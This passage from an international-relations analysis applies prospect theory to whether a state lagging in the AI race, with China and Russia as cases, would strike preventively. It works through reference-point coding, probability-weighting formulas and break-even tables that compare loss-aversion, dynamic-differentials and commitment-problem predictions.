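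*De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) offers another reason for the mixed results. In one experiment, 500 students chose how many lines of blurry Greek text to transcribe. They had a 50 per cent chance of earning 20 cents a line. Otherwise they would get either $20 or nothing, however many lines they transcribed. Raising the chance of the $20 changed what students expected to earn without changing the reward for work, so it should have affected only those who judged their earnings against their expectations.

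About three-quarters of the students were loss-averse, but the rest gave gains more weight than losses. The two groups responded differently, so averaging them hid much of the effect. Once Campos-Mercade and colleagues accounted for this, they found strong support for expectations as reference points, in this experiment and in a second one with 1,024 people. Expectations did not explain all the behaviour, and they think the status quo may also play a part. Baillon and colleagues, who used larger payoffs, had found little support for expectations.

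Given this evidence, an analyst should start by assuming that leaders use today's position as their reference point, and switch to the expected lag only if leaders have expected it for some time and planned around it. A recent intelligence forecast of permanent inferiority would not be enough.

### The circularity problem

The main error is to infer the reference point from the risky act it is meant to explain. Levy's example is Saddam Hussein, who refused to leave Kuwait after invading it in 1990. Saddam may already have regarded Kuwait as his and risked war to avoid losing it. Or he may still have used Iraq's position before the invasion as his reference point, found that position unacceptable and judged the risk of war tolerable. Analysts cannot infer his reference point from the refusal alone, because both explanations fit it.

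An analyst can explain inaction just as easily by saying that the lagging state's leaders had grown used to being behind. The economist Stephen Cheung and co-authors remark that a cynic might say researchers choose whatever reference point their study requires.

Evidence of a leader's reference point should come from before the decision to use force, which may have been made months before the attack. Leaders who have already decided will probably describe the use of force as defending what is theirs, because that helps persuade colleagues and the public. Levy warns that a policy preference can determine the reference point someone talks about, rather than result from it.

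### Coding before the outcome is known

The analyst first names the people who would decide on the use of force and sets a cut-off date for the evidence. For a historical case, the date should fall before the decision. A second person should code the same documents without seeing the analyst's answer.

The best evidence of leaders' reference point is private records of their discussions, where these exist. Plans, budgets and instructions to officials or the armed forces are the next best, followed by speeches to domestic audiences. Statements to foreigners are the weakest, because a government that wants concessions has a reason to tell its rival that it would count any retreat as a loss. A Chinese complaint to Washington that export controls hold back China's development is therefore weaker evidence than a budget based on the assumption that the controls will last.

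| Reference point | Wording that counts as evidence | Wording that is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Today's position | We must not give up what we have | We are strong |
| A remembered position | We must recover our former place | Our history is glorious |
| A declared goal | Missing the target would be a failure, and named officials must answer for it | The target again, with no date or money attached |
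| The rival's level | Success means matching or passing the rival | Our rival has more chips |
| An expected lag | Our plans assume that the rival will stay ahead | We will fall behind unless we work harder |

Leaders who say "we are behind" may mean that they have failed, that they are starting from a low base, or that they will have to live with the gap. The statement alone is not enough to code their reference point. The analyst should also look at what they say next and whether spending follows.

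When leaders disagree, the analyst should code each leader's reference point separately and then identify who has the power to decide. Levy rejects the idea of a single collective reference point for a whole government. One leader's reference point may be enough when that leader dominates, as in Stalin's Soviet Union. In other governments, groups can take more or less risk than their members would individually. Averaging would also mislead, because if one powerful minister measures gains and losses from 70 units and another from 20, the average of 45 describes neither. The analyst should instead call such a government divided and make a prediction for each faction.

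The analyst should also write down in advance what could change the coding, such as a new leader or a plan that drops an old target. A single angry speech should not change it unless similar language starts to appear in budgets and orders.

### Coding China

China's State Council set the country's best-known AI goals in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017. The plan called for China to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Council also admitted that China was behind developed countries, with large gaps in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

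Chinese leaders were therefore already measuring progress from a position of weakness. If they measure from their current position, a steady lag of some months is no change, and only a widening gap counts as a loss. But even a steady lag will count as a loss once 2030 arrives if they measure from the goal set for that year.

President Xi Jinping's later remarks support the goal but also bring in the rival. In October 2018, he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI was a means of gaining the initiative in global technological competition and that China must hold the core technologies in its own hands. At another Politburo session in April 2025, he said that China had become much stronger in AI overall but still had weaknesses in theory and core technology, and he told officials to face the gap and redouble their efforts. By the wording test, this is a call to catch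 up, with no sign that he accepted a permanent lag.

A leader's reference point may also be a position the country once held. Xi has said in speeches on science that China repeatedly missed technological revolutions in modern times and fell from a strong country to one that others could bully. His general aim of "national rejuvenation" also implies recovering a former position. He is therefore more likely to see permanent inferiority in AI as a repeat of an old loss. But he uses such language about many subjects, so it is weak evidence about AI in particular.

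More recent documents put more weight on using AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for adoption of new kinds of intelligent devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The party's October 2025 proposals for the 2026–30 five-year plan call for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in technologies such as chips, and for China to seize the commanding heights in applying AI to industry. In his New Year address for 2026, Xi praised the competition among Chinese AI models and progress on domestic chips.

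Beijing may be quietly replacing the goal of leading in research with one it is more likely to reach. Or it may still want both and be using its strength in manufacturing to achieve them. The demand for extraordinary measures on chips favours the second interpretation, since a government that had accepted a lasting lag would have less reason to make such a demand.

Leaders may also measure research and adoption separately. *Prospect theory and foreign policy decision-making* raises the difficulty of identifying a reference point when outcomes have several dimensions, and in Kőszegi and Rabin's model people feel gains and losses in each dimension separately. Suppose China gained 10 units of influence through adoption and lost 10 by falling behind in research. Its total influence would be unchanged, but leaders who gave losses twice the weight of gains would feel 10 units worse off.

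### Is Beijing content to follow?

If China's leaders are content with the "fast follower" course that Mueller describes, their reference point is a short, stable lag combined with wide use of AI. Trailing by eight months would then feel like no change to them, though falling eight years behind would still be a loss.

Delaney suggests that China might never attack American AI projects, in part because it is confident that it can follow quickly. Leaders who came to expect permanent inferiority would have lost that confidence. China's confidence therefore helps to explain its patience now, but it is little help in predicting how those leaders would act.

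Reported doubts in China about whether language models can lead to superintelligence have a similar effect. Delaney suggests that sceptics may work on different designs that need fewer chips, and that the Chinese establishment may find it hard to take futuristic talk of decisive advantage seriously. Leaders who share these doubts can see that American language models are ahead without believing that China has lost the race that matters. Kőszegi and Rabin's model implies that if the doubts proved wrong, these leaders would feel nearly all the lag as a loss.

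The public record supports treating China's declared goal, together with an expectation that it will keep catching up, as its leaders' reference point. This deserves only moderate confidence, because the evidence that they have not publicly accepted permanent inferiority is stronger than the evidence about the position from which they privately measure gains and losses. Their public statements are consistent with being a fast follower as either their real aim or just a sensible way to act while they are behind.

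The most useful missing evidence is what Politburo members say to each other about AGI, since official summaries of their meetings leave out disagreements. Military plans that assumed a lasting American lead would also be very useful. All the documents and speeches cited above date from before the autumn of 2026, when METR measured faster progress at Anthropic and analysts began to warn that Chinese models might fall further behind. An analyst coding China's reference point at the end of 2026 should first check whether Xi describes the gap differently and whether officials still treat 2030 as a deadline.

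### Coding Russia

In September 2017, Russian President Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world and that nobody should have a monopoly. At a Moscow conference in November 2023, he called Western dominance of the field unacceptable and dangerous, and promised more support for Russian research.

These statements fit a fear of dependence better than a desire to be first. Russia is much further behind than China, and Delaney argues that it may have more reason to sabotage a frontrunner's AI projects because it cannot otherwise compete. Its leaders may already expect to trail in AI and measure their position by something else, such as nuclear parity with the United States. In that case, they would care little about a wider gap in AI models but would count any threat to their nuclear forces as a serious loss. This coding deserves low confidence because it relies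 on a few public remarks by one man. Evidence of how Russian military planners expect AI to affect the nuclear balance would improve it most.

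## What loss-aversion accounts predict

An analyst who has coded the leaders' reference point can use prospect theory to predict whether they would use force. The analyst can express this prediction as a break-even chance, the lowest chance of success at which a state would choose a preventive strike over accepting the lag.

In the running example, the state holds 50 units of influence. It keeps them if a strike succeeds, loses them all if a strike fails, and has 20 left if it accepts a deep lag. Leaders who maximise expected value need at least a 40 per cent chance of success to strike, because 40 per cent of 50 is 20. Prospect theory changes both the values and the probabilities in that calculation.

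### How people value gains and losses

In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman gave the theory exact formulas and fitted them to the choices of 25 graduate students. On their median estimates, a gain of x units has the value

x^0.88

and a loss of x units has the value

−2.25 × x^0.88.

With this exponent, each further unit matters less. A loss of 10 units has a value of −17.1, while a loss of 20 has a value of −31.4, so the second 10 units hurt less than the first. This diminishing sensitivity draws people towards risk when they face losses and away from it when they face gains.

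The multiplier of 2.25 represents loss aversion. A gain of 10 units has a value of 7.6, less than half the weight of an equal loss. The students' answers to a direct question fit this well. The median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if it came with an even chance of winning at least $202.

### How people weigh probabilities

People also treat a probability p as if it were a different number, its decision weight:

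w(p) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)^(1/k)

The median estimate of k was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

| Probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 17% |
| 50% | 42% | 45% |
| 90% | 71% | 77% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

People give small probabilities too much weight and moderate and large ones too little. The weight rises most steeply in the last step to certainty, which is called the certainty effect. When a loss goes from 90 per cent likely to certain, its probability rises by 10 points but its weight rises by 23. If a gamble could end in either of two losses, the worse one gets the weight of its own probability and the milder one gets the remainder.

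Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, illustrate the result with a choice between losing $900 for sure and a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000. The average loss is the same, but a large majority of people take the gamble. Kahneman and Renshon attribute this partly to the curved value function, but think the certainty effect is probably more important. The formulas support this view. Curvature makes the sure loss feel 91 per cent as bad as losing $1,000, only slightly worse than the gamble's 90 per cent. The weighting function lowers the gamble's figure to 77 per cent.

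### A deep lag that leaders consider certain

Suppose the leaders measure from today's 50 units. Accepting the lag is a sure loss of 30, and a failed strike is a loss of 50. The leaders are indifferent when

2.25 × 30^0.88 = 2.25 × w(chance of failure) × 50^0.88.

The multiplier cancels, so the weight of failure has to equal (30/50)^0.88, or 0.64. A 76 per cent chance of failure has that weight, so the leaders would strike with only a 24 per cent chance of success, even though striking would leave them with 12 units on average and acceptance would leave them with 20.

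If the leaders have already adjusted to 20 units, acceptance feels like no change, success like a gain of 30 and failure like a loss of 20. The gamble now mixes gains with losses, so the multiplier no longer cancels, and the leaders need a 69 per cent chance of success before they will gamble.

| What leaders measure from | Break-even chance |
|---|---|
| An aspiration of 80 | 27% |
| Today's position of 50 | 24% |
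| 37, after partly adjusting to the lag | 33% |
| 29, after adjusting further | 45% |
| 20, after adjusting fully | 69% |
| Any position, if leaders maximise expected value | 40% |

The two partly adjusted positions are based on how quickly American and Asian students adjusted to a falling share price in an experiment by Arkes and colleagues. The leaders' reference point would have to fall to about 32 before they became as cautious as leaders who maximise expected value.

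In this example, leaders who aspire to 80 units need slightly better odds before they strike than leaders who measure from 50, because even a successful strike leaves them 30 short. The most dissatisfied government may therefore not take the biggest risks, since its choice also depends on whether force could bring its leaders to the position they measure from.

Loss aversion in the strict sense never encourages a strike in these examples. It has no effect when every outcome is a loss, and it discourages a strike when success would be a gain. If the loss-aversion multiplier were 1 instead of 2.25, leaders who had adjusted to 20 units would need only a 39 per cent chance of success to strike. The willingness to gamble comes from the curvature of the value function and the weighting of probabilities, so saying that leaders will fight because they hate losses is misleading.

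The break-even chance refers to the odds as leaders see them, which may be too high. Kahneman and Renshon report that people who started small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80 per cent or more, when the real chance was about one in three. If leaders believed a strike had a 30 per cent chance of success when the true chance was 15 per cent, those measuring from 50 would go ahead. An intelligence service that knew only the true odds would wrongly predict restraint.

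### Why the last few points of certainty matter

As long as the lag is uncertain, waiting is also a gamble. As Levy pointed out in 2011, a state in decline does not know how far it will fall, what its adversary will want, or whether a later war will come. Leaders who measure gains and losses from 50 units then compare two gambles, either of which might leave them with no loss.

| Certainty of the deep lag | Break-even chance, expected value | Break-even chance, measuring from 50 |
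|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 76% |
| 80% | 52% | 54% |
| 90% | 46% | 44% |
| 95% | 43% | 36% |
| 99% | 41% | 28% |
| 100% | 40% | 24% |

When the lag is only 50 per cent likely, leaders who treat it as a loss are more cautious than leaders who maximise expected value. They lean towards waiting because they give the lag a weight of only 45 per cent and give the strike's 30 per cent chance of failure a weight of 33 per cent.

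The two kinds of leader need the same odds when the lag is about 86 per cent likely. Above that point, the loss-coded leaders quickly become bolder. When the likelihood of the lag rises from 90 to 100 per cent, the break-even chance drops by 6 points under expected value and by 20 points under prospect theory. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent lowers it by about 6 points under both.

This makes the prediction depend on small differences in probability that intelligence agencies can hardly detect. The break-even chance differs by 8 points between a 95 per cent and a 99 per cent chance of permanent inferiority. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that the weighting function behaves erratically near its ends, where people may exaggerate a tiny probability or ignore it. Their formula fits well only between 5 and 95 per cent. Leaders who see a 1 per cent chance of escaping the lag may therefore give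 it too much weight or none.

How advisers describe the forecast could matter as much as the forecast itself. Kahneman and Renshon observe that certainties are more persuasive in policy debates than probabilities. If advisers summarised a 90 per cent forecast as "inevitable" and the leaders believed it, the leaders' break-even chance would fall from 44 to 24 per cent without any new evidence.

People can also mistake a conditional forecast for a certain one. Kahneman and Renshon describe a game that gave players a 25 per cent chance of reaching a second stage. Before the game started, players had to choose what they would receive if they got there: $30 for sure, or an 80 per cent chance of $45. Seventy-four per cent chose the $30. When the experimenters offered the same overall odds in a single stage, 58 per cent preferred the chance of $45. In the two-stage version, players had treated the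 $30 as certain although they had only a one in four chance of getting it, which psychologists call pseudo-certainty.

Kahneman and Renshon see the same mistake in Israel's debate over returning the Sinai peninsula to Egypt in the 1970s. Hawks stressed that the territory would certainly be valuable in a war, but neglected the possibility that returning it would make war less likely. In the AI case, leaders might reason that if the rival automates its research, their country will certainly fall behind permanently. If they think automation is 50 per cent likely but ignore that uncertainty, they will act on a break-even chance of 24 per cent instead of 76 per cent.

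### Shallow losses do not make leaders reckless

Writers who apply prospect theory to foreign policy often say that leaders take risks when they believe they are losing. In the formula, risk-taking also depends on the size of the loss. All the figures below assume that the lag is certain and that leaders measure gains and losses from 50.

| Units left after the lag | Break-even chance, expected value | Break-even chance, measuring from 50 |
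|---|---|---|
| 45 | 90% | 93% |
| 35 | 70% | 67% |
| 30 | 60% | 51% |
| 20 | 40% | 24% |
| 10 | 20% | 7% |

Leaders who face a sure fall from 50 units to 45 need a 93 per cent chance of success before they will strike, slightly more than the expected-value figure. Although they see the fall as a loss, a strike would add a small chance of losing everything, and people exaggerate small chances. Seeing the fall as a loss makes leaders bolder only when they would lose more than about 12 of their 50 units by lagging.

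If Fearon is right that secure nuclear forces limit how far a state lags on vital matters, prospect theory gives little reason to expect it to attack, even if its leaders complain bitterly about falling behind.

A modest but believable improvement in the lagging state's prospects could do more to keep loss-coded leaders from striking than an expected-value calculation would imply. In the deeper rows, if a concession by the rival raises what the state would keep from 20 to 30 units, the break-even chance rises from 24 to 51 per cent, compared with a rise from 40 to 60 under expected value.

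### How far the figures depend on the parameters

The 1992 estimates come from a small group of students choosing between sums of no more than $400. Individual students were also inconsistent, with an average correlation of 0.55 between their answers when the experimenters repeated a question on another day. Tversky and Kahneman also found no general trait of risk aversion or risk seeking, so a leader's caution about one kind of gamble is weak evidence of how cautious that leader would be about another.

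Removing one part of the theory at a time shows which parts affect the prediction most. When the alternative is a deep lag that is certain, the break-even chance, measured from 50, is 36 per cent with curvature but no probability weighting, and 28 per cent with weighting but no curvature.

Maresca (2025), in *Cognitive Biases are Critical in Conflict Bargaining*, tries other values for curvature, loss aversion and probability weighting. One set has less loss aversion and weaker distortions of probability (curvature 0.83, loss aversion 1.5, weighting 0.85). Another has much stronger curvature (curvature 0.6, loss aversion 2, weighting 0.8). He chose these values to illustrate a model and did not estimate them from data, but they are useful for checking which results hold when the parameters change.

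| Situation | Expected value | 1992 estimates | Maresca's mild set | Maresca's strongly curved set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain deep lag, measuring from 50 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 20% |
| Deep lag 90% likely, measuring from 50 | 46% | 44% | 42% | 33% |
| Deep lag 50% likely, measuring from 50 | 70% | 76% | 70% | 66% |
| Certain shallow lag, measuring from 50 | 90% | 93% | 89% | 79% |
| Certain deep lag, measuring from 20 | 40% | 69% | 52% | 64% |

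Under every set of estimates, when a deep lag is certain, leaders who measure from 50 are bolder than they would be if they maximised expected value, and leaders who have adjusted to 20 are more cautious. The step from 90 per cent to certainty also always has an unusually large effect. The predictions for uncertain and shallow lags are less secure, because leaders gamble more readily in both cases if curvature is strong. An analyst should therefore not rely on the extra caution that the 1992 estimates imply.

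None of these sets covers a catastrophe. Levy noted in 1997 that the usual pattern of risk-taking may not hold for catastrophic losses. In the running example, a state whose strike fails loses its influence but remains intact. If failure could bring nuclear war, the choice would be so unlike the students' gambles that the formulas' break-even chances would mean little.

### Counting influence in units

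*Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory* (O'Neill, 1998) raises a more basic difficulty, arguing that terms like "risk-averse" have a clear meaning only if equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts of something. This is true of dollars but not of most things states fight over.

His example is an investor who puts money away for ten years at an unknown rate of interest. An observer can classify the investor's preferences in the same decision as risk-seeking if the outcomes are described as interest rates, and as risk-averse if they are described as final sums of money.

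"Units of influence" have the same weakness. If the 20 units left after a deep lag included all the disputes that leaders cared about most, they might be worth as much as 35 ordinary units. The expected-value threshold would then be 70 per cent and the loss-coded one 67, and the large difference between the theories would almost disappear. The break-even chances are best used to compare situations on the same scale. An analyst cannot use them to predict that a real government will strike at 24 per cent and hold back at 23.

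### A rational state can gamble too

O'Neill also warns against reading psychology into a risky choice, since leaders who pick the more uncertain option may simply think it is better on average. In the running example, a state that strikes with a 45 per cent chance of success, when the alternative is a deep lag that is certain, is acting on expected value. Only an attack with a chance of success between 24 and 40 per cent would distinguish the theories.

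Even an attack at those odds could be rational if the alternatives were bad enough. Suppose a government will fall unless it keeps at least 30 units. Accepting inferiority would leave it with 20, and it would certainly fall, so attacking is better if it offers any chance of keeping 30. Levy observes that leaders in international crises often conclude that all their options are bad. Leaders in that position can gamble without overweighting anything.

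*Three Theories of Choice and Their Psychology of Losses* reviews this dispute in psychology, comparing expected-utility theory and prospect theory with risk-sensitivity theory, in which people take risks when a safe option would not meet their needs. The theories differ over whether loss aversion is a stable trait or a response to circumstances. The review notes growing evidence against treating loss aversion as a fundamental regularity.

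Leaders might gamble out of need or because of a reference point, and an analyst can look for evidence that distinguishes the two explanations. If they gamble out of need, their choice should depend on the minimum they must keep, not on whether they held 50 or 35 units beforehand. If they gamble because of a reference point, two governments facing the same future but with different pasts should behave differently. Private discussion of what the regime needs to survive would support the first explanation, while discussion of what the country had no right to give up would support the second.

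### When concessions feel like losses

Loss aversion also affects the chance of a settlement. Kahneman and Renshon explain that negotiators count their own concessions as losses and the other side's as gains. If two countries each cut their arsenals by 10 per cent, both will feel that they gave up more than they received. Levy concluded more generally from this asymmetry that states find it easier to cooperate over distributing gains than losses.

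With the 1992 values, a state that gives up 10 units has to receive about 25 to feel compensated. Suppose the AI leader offers access to its models in return for missile cuts, and each side would give up 10 units and receive 10. Both will reject the exchange, even though an outsider would call it fair. They could still agree if each side received things it valued much more than the other did.

Loss aversion does not apply to things that people hold in order to trade, so a government may easily give up an asset it acquired as a bargaining chip. A lagging state might therefore give up export licences it introduced last year much more readily than missiles it has relied on for decades.

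Kahneman and Renshon describe evidence that people value a proposal less when it comes from an adversary, a bias known as reactive devaluation. In commitment-problem models, the lagging state doubts that the leader will keep its promises. Reactive devaluation adds to this difficulty because the state also undervalues concessions the leader delivers immediately.

Both sides can also feel they are losing at the same time, because people adapt to gains quickly and to losses slowly. If two powers start with 50 units each and the AI leader then takes 30 from the laggard, the leader may already regard 80 as its own while the laggard still measures its position from 50. Those reference points add up to 130, so any division of the 100 units will leave at least one side feeling a loss, and a compromise of 65 to 35 will leave both feeling one.

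Maresca shows how conflicting claims of this kind can cause war even when there is no commitment problem and each state knows the other's strength. He replaces the rational states in Fearon's basic bargaining model with states that follow prospect theory. In his simplest case, where each side regards the whole prize as its own, loss aversion alone still leaves room for a deal, but curvature in the value function or probability weighting can remove it.

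In the running example, suppose both states think all 100 units are rightfully theirs and each has an even chance of winning a war. Any settlement is a sure loss for both, while a war offers each a chance of losing nothing. With the 1992 values, and if a war destroyed nothing, each side would insist on about 59 units, so no division could satisfy both.

This result holds only if war would destroy less than about 13 per cent of the prize. If war destroys 20 per cent, each side will settle for about 45 units, and a deal becomes possible again. Since a major war would destroy far more than that, rival claims are more likely to block agreement when the alternative is sabotage or a limited clash. The prediction also requires extreme claims on both sides. *Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining* examines four kinds of reference point in the same model, because the choice strongly affects how far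 prospect theory and expected value diverge.

### Predictions about declining great powers

Levy derived several hypotheses about states from the psychology. Leaders should take more risks to keep a position than to improve it. After a setback, they should take larger risks to recover than expected value would justify. Because they adjust slowly, the money and effort they have already spent should continue to influence them.

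The first hypothesis implies that a country that once led in AI and then fell behind is more likely to gamble than one that never led. American leaders who had lost their lead would be trying to regain something they once had, while Russian leaders, who have trailed throughout, would mostly be giving up a hope of leading. The hypothesis about past spending suggests that a government will keep spending heavily on a national AI programme long after it has stopped gaining on the rival.

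Levy also proposed that it is easier to deter a state from making gains than from recovering losses. If he is right, the AI leader's threats of retaliation will work less well against a laggard that thinks it is restoring the old balance. The leader may not notice this, because it will see the laggard's action as an attempt to take something from it.

Time can strengthen or weaken these effects. Levy cites evidence that people discount future gains more than future losses, so a distant lag matters more in a decision today than an equally distant benefit. But Kahneman and Renshon suggest that the worst prospect is a loss both sure and immediate. A lag that grows by a unit or two a year may never feel to leaders like a sudden, certain loss, and each step is small enough that the 1992 estimates predict caution.

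In *Balancing Risks*, Jeffrey Taliaferro combines prospect theory with defensive realism, which sees states mainly as seekers of security. He uses the resulting balance-of-risk theory to explain why great powers get stuck in costly, distant conflicts that their leaders enter to avoid losing power or status.

Such leaders persist as losses mount. More surprisingly, Taliaferro argues, they also take risks against other great powers to keep a failing intervention going. Applied to AI, the theory suggests that a state that expected to lose influence everywhere might cling to a weak ally or a disputed territory, spend heavily to hold it, and threaten the leading AI power when it interfered, rather than attack that power's data centres. An analyst who watched only for attacks on laboratories could miss this.

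Carlson and Dacey (2006), in *Sequential Analysis of Deterrence Games with a Declining Status Quo*, test the common verbal claims with a formal game. In the game, a challenger whose position is getting worse decides whether to threaten a defender without knowing how the defender ranks the possible outcomes. The paper compares a challenger that follows expected utility theory with one that follows prospect theory.

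Carlson and Dacey examine two claims about how the challenger behaves when it values the status quo positively and when it values it negatively. They find that neither claim holds in all conditions and that in some conditions both are false. To predict the challenger's behaviour, an analyst has to know how its position compares with the game's other major payoffs, as well as whether it sees that position as a loss and how likely a further loss is. The shallow lag in the running example illustrates this, since the leaders see it as a loss but still need a 93 per cent chance of success.

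*The Sensitivity of Critical Risk Values to Small Changes* (2008) adds that the decision to threaten can depend on very small changes in how the challenger values the status quo. In the running example, if lagging for certain left the state with 22 units instead of 20, its break-even chance would rise from 24 to 28 per cent. A government that saw a 26 per cent chance of success would strike at 20 units and hold back at 22, a difference no outside observer could measure.

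### From one leader to a government

The formulas all describe individuals, but states decide through groups. Levy considers this a serious limit because prospect theory does not explain how people with different reference points reach a joint decision. The theory also does not explain how states respond to each other, so Carlson, Dacey and Maresca had to use game theory for that part.

A state's decision rules can matter more than its leaders' psychology. Suppose three ministers must choose between accepting a certain deep lag and launching a strike with a 35 per cent chance of success. Two have a reference point of 50 units and need at least a 24 per cent chance of success to support a strike. The third has adjusted to 20 units and needs 69 per cent. If a majority decides, the state strikes. If a strike requires unanimity, the state accepts the lag. If the third minister controls the armed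 forces, that minister may block the strike before the other two can vote on it.

Groups do not reliably correct individual biases. Kahneman and Renshon cite research in which people were more inclined to keep investing in a failing project when a group considered the decision, and when the person who had started the project was still in charge. Both conditions are common in government. Kahneman and Renshon also point out that leaders on the losing side may personally have nothing more to lose by continuing, even when their country has more to lose.

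The objection therefore does not show whether the prediction should shift toward a strike or away from one. Once an analyst has a break-even chance for each faction, the prediction depends on who can order a strike and who can block one.

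## Comparing the predictions case by case

Dynamic differentials theory, commitment-problem models and loss-aversion accounts often predict the same act for different reasons, so one attack can seem to confirm all three. To find cases where their predictions differ, an analyst has to vary how deep the lag is, how certain it is and whether leaders see it as a loss, while holding everything else fixed.

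The table compares the predictions for a state about as strong as its only serious rival. In every row but the last, force has an even chance of success. "Uncertain" means leaders think the lag is 50 per cent likely. "Certain" means they are sure of it and see no remedy short of force. "Accepted" means they already measure gains and losses from the position the lag would leave them in. The percentages are break-even chances for a preventive strike in the running example.

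| Lag | Coding | Dynamic differentials theory | Commitment-problem models | Loss-aversion accounts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, certain | Loss | Major war | War | Strike (24%) | Agree on force |
| Deep, certain | Accepted | Major war | War | No strike (69%) | Conflict |
| Deep, uncertain | Loss | Hard-line policy, crises | War, unless waiting is safe | No strike (76%) | Conflict |
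| Deep, uncertain | Accepted | Hard-line policy, crises | War, unless waiting is safe | No strike (89%) | Conflict |
| Shallow, certain | Loss | Restraint | Peace | No strike (93%) | Agree on restraint |
| Shallow, certain | Accepted | Restraint | Peace | No strike (98%) | Agree on restraint |
| Shallow, uncertain | Loss | Restraint | Peace | No strike (98%) | Agree on restraint |
| Shallow, uncertain | Accepted | Restraint | Peace | No strike (99%) | Agree on restraint |
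| Deep, certain, but only a 30% chance of success | Loss | Concessions, search for allies | Peace, if the odds would fall only to 20% | Strike (24%) | Conflict |

The table leaves out nuclear weapons. Under both rationalist accounts, nuclear powers have little reason to fight an all-out war with each other, so for them "war" in those columns should usually be read as crises, threats or limited strikes.

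The columns also describe different kinds of force. In the commitment model, the winner of a war decides how to divide everything from then on, whereas a successful strike only lets the state keep the 50 units it already has. Some of the conflicts between predictions in the table come from this difference in what force can win, not from psychology.

### The cells that matter most

All three accounts predict force when a deep, certain lag counts as a loss. An analyst can be more confident in this prediction than in any other, but an attack would not help show which account is right. Inaction would be more informative because it would count against all three.

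The predictions differ when the leaders have already accepted the same lag. The rationalist accounts still predict force, because the leaders' future is just as bad. Prospect theory predicts that they will hold back, because a strike would risk the 20 units they think of as theirs.

That contrast holds for a strike that could only restore the old position. If the leaders thought they could win a war for all 100 units, with 20 destroyed in the fighting, they would need only about a 47 per cent chance of victory to choose war, even after accepting the lag. Prospect theory would then narrowly predict war at even odds too. The analyst therefore has to find out what the leaders hoped to win.

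Real cases of this kind may also be hard to interpret. A government that has had years to get used to a lag has probably also had time to find allies or rebuild its forces. If it stays at peace, Copeland's theory can explain this by the government's improved prospects, without assuming that its reference point changed.

A weak state is a better test. With a 30 per cent chance of success, a strike would leave it with 15 units on average, compared with 20 if it accepted the lag, so only leaders who count the lag as a loss would be expected to strike. In the commitment model, however, the decision depends on how far the odds will fall as well as how good they are now. A state whose chance of winning would drop from 30 to 20 per cent keeps the peace by a narrow margin, while one facing a drop from 30 to 10 per cent fights. A strike at poor odds is therefore evidence of loss aversion only if accepting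 the lag would have left the state better off on average.

The models' conflicting predictions for an uncertain deep lag are less useful than they look. The commitment model predicts war at even odds mainly because the winner gains so much. But if a strike is the only option, leaders who maximise expected value need a 70 per cent chance of success, so at even odds they would wait too.

In her contribution to Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that states are most likely to miscalculate what a rival can do during a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. But prospect theory gives a reason to worry that openness could convince the laggard that it has lost for good.

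Sabotage, the response Hendrycks and colleagues most expect, is even less useful for telling the accounts apart, because all of them can explain it. Suppose a state certain of a deep lag would have 20 units, and a failed act of sabotage would take away only 5 of them. Leaders who maximise expected value would then try sabotage if it had at least a 14 per cent chance of success, and leaders who had accepted the lag would try it if it had at least a 25 per cent chance. A campaign of cyberattacks against a rival's data centres would therefore be weak evidence of how the attacker's leaders think if they had little to lose from failure.

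### Combining the commitment model with prospect theory

An analyst can use the commitment model and prospect theory together because they address different questions. With the commitment model, the analyst can estimate how much a state would lose by accepting the lag, from how little a stronger rival would have to concede. Prospect theory offers no way to estimate that loss, but it describes how leaders weigh it against a gamble.

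In the commitment model, a state in a deep lag is left with 16 units if the rival sets the terms afterwards and 36 if the state sets them itself. Replacing the invented 20 with these figures gives the following break-even chances for a strike.

| Who sets the terms after the lag | Units left | Expected value | Lag counts as a loss from 50 | Leaders have accepted the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival | 16 | 32% | 15% | 58% |
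| The lagging state | 36 | 72% | 70% | 92% |

If leaders count the lag as a loss, changing the bargaining terms moves the break-even chance by 55 points. When the rival sets the terms, changing whether leaders count the lag as a loss moves it by 43 points. An analyst who studied only the leaders' psychology could therefore miss the larger effect. A state that still has something its rival needs may hold back even if its leaders resent every unit they lose.

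Movsisyan's *The Second-Order Impact of Relative Power on Outcomes of Crisis Bargaining* (2021) builds the psychology into a commitment-problem model. It starts from a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. Fearon found that the states never fight if each small concession changes the military odds only slightly. Every demand leaves the weaker state indifferent between conceding and fighting, so it could rationally give way step by step until it had nothing left.

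Movsisyan doubts this, because governments find even minor territorial concessions hard to extract without force. In the dissertation, Movsisyan assumes that a state expecting a loss becomes readier to take risks and gives more weight to the future, and the simulations then produce results substantially different from Fearon's. Movsisyan regards this as an extension of rational choice, since the leaders still choose what they most prefer. On that view, the two families of theory disagree partly about what leaders want, and both can accept that leaders calculate.

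Giving more weight to the future can be enough to change the prediction from peace to war. The table's prediction of peace when the lag is shallow assumes that leaders value next year at 0.9 of this year. If they value it at more than about 0.94 and the rival sets the terms, the commitment model predicts war, even though the state's chance of winning would fall only from 50 to 45 per cent. The table's predictions for shallow lags are therefore less reliable for an unusually patient government.

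Powell and Maresca reach different conclusions about whether a deal is always possible because they consider different kinds of deals. Powell argues that because war is costly, there is always some agreement that both sides prefer to fighting, even if both like taking risks. Maresca finds that clashing reference points can rule out any such agreement, but considers only fixed divisions of the prize, while Powell's argument also allows lotteries. Two evenly matched governments that both reject a 50–50 split could toss a coin for the whole prize, which would give them the odds of a war without the destruction. But nobody could make the loser hand over the prize, so the lack of enforcement still helps to explain the war even when psychology rules out a compromise.

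### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

The rationalist and loss-aversion accounts are easier to tell apart by how a state's leaders respond when one part of the situation changes than by whether the state attacks. The decision to attack or not is usually too little evidence to choose between them.

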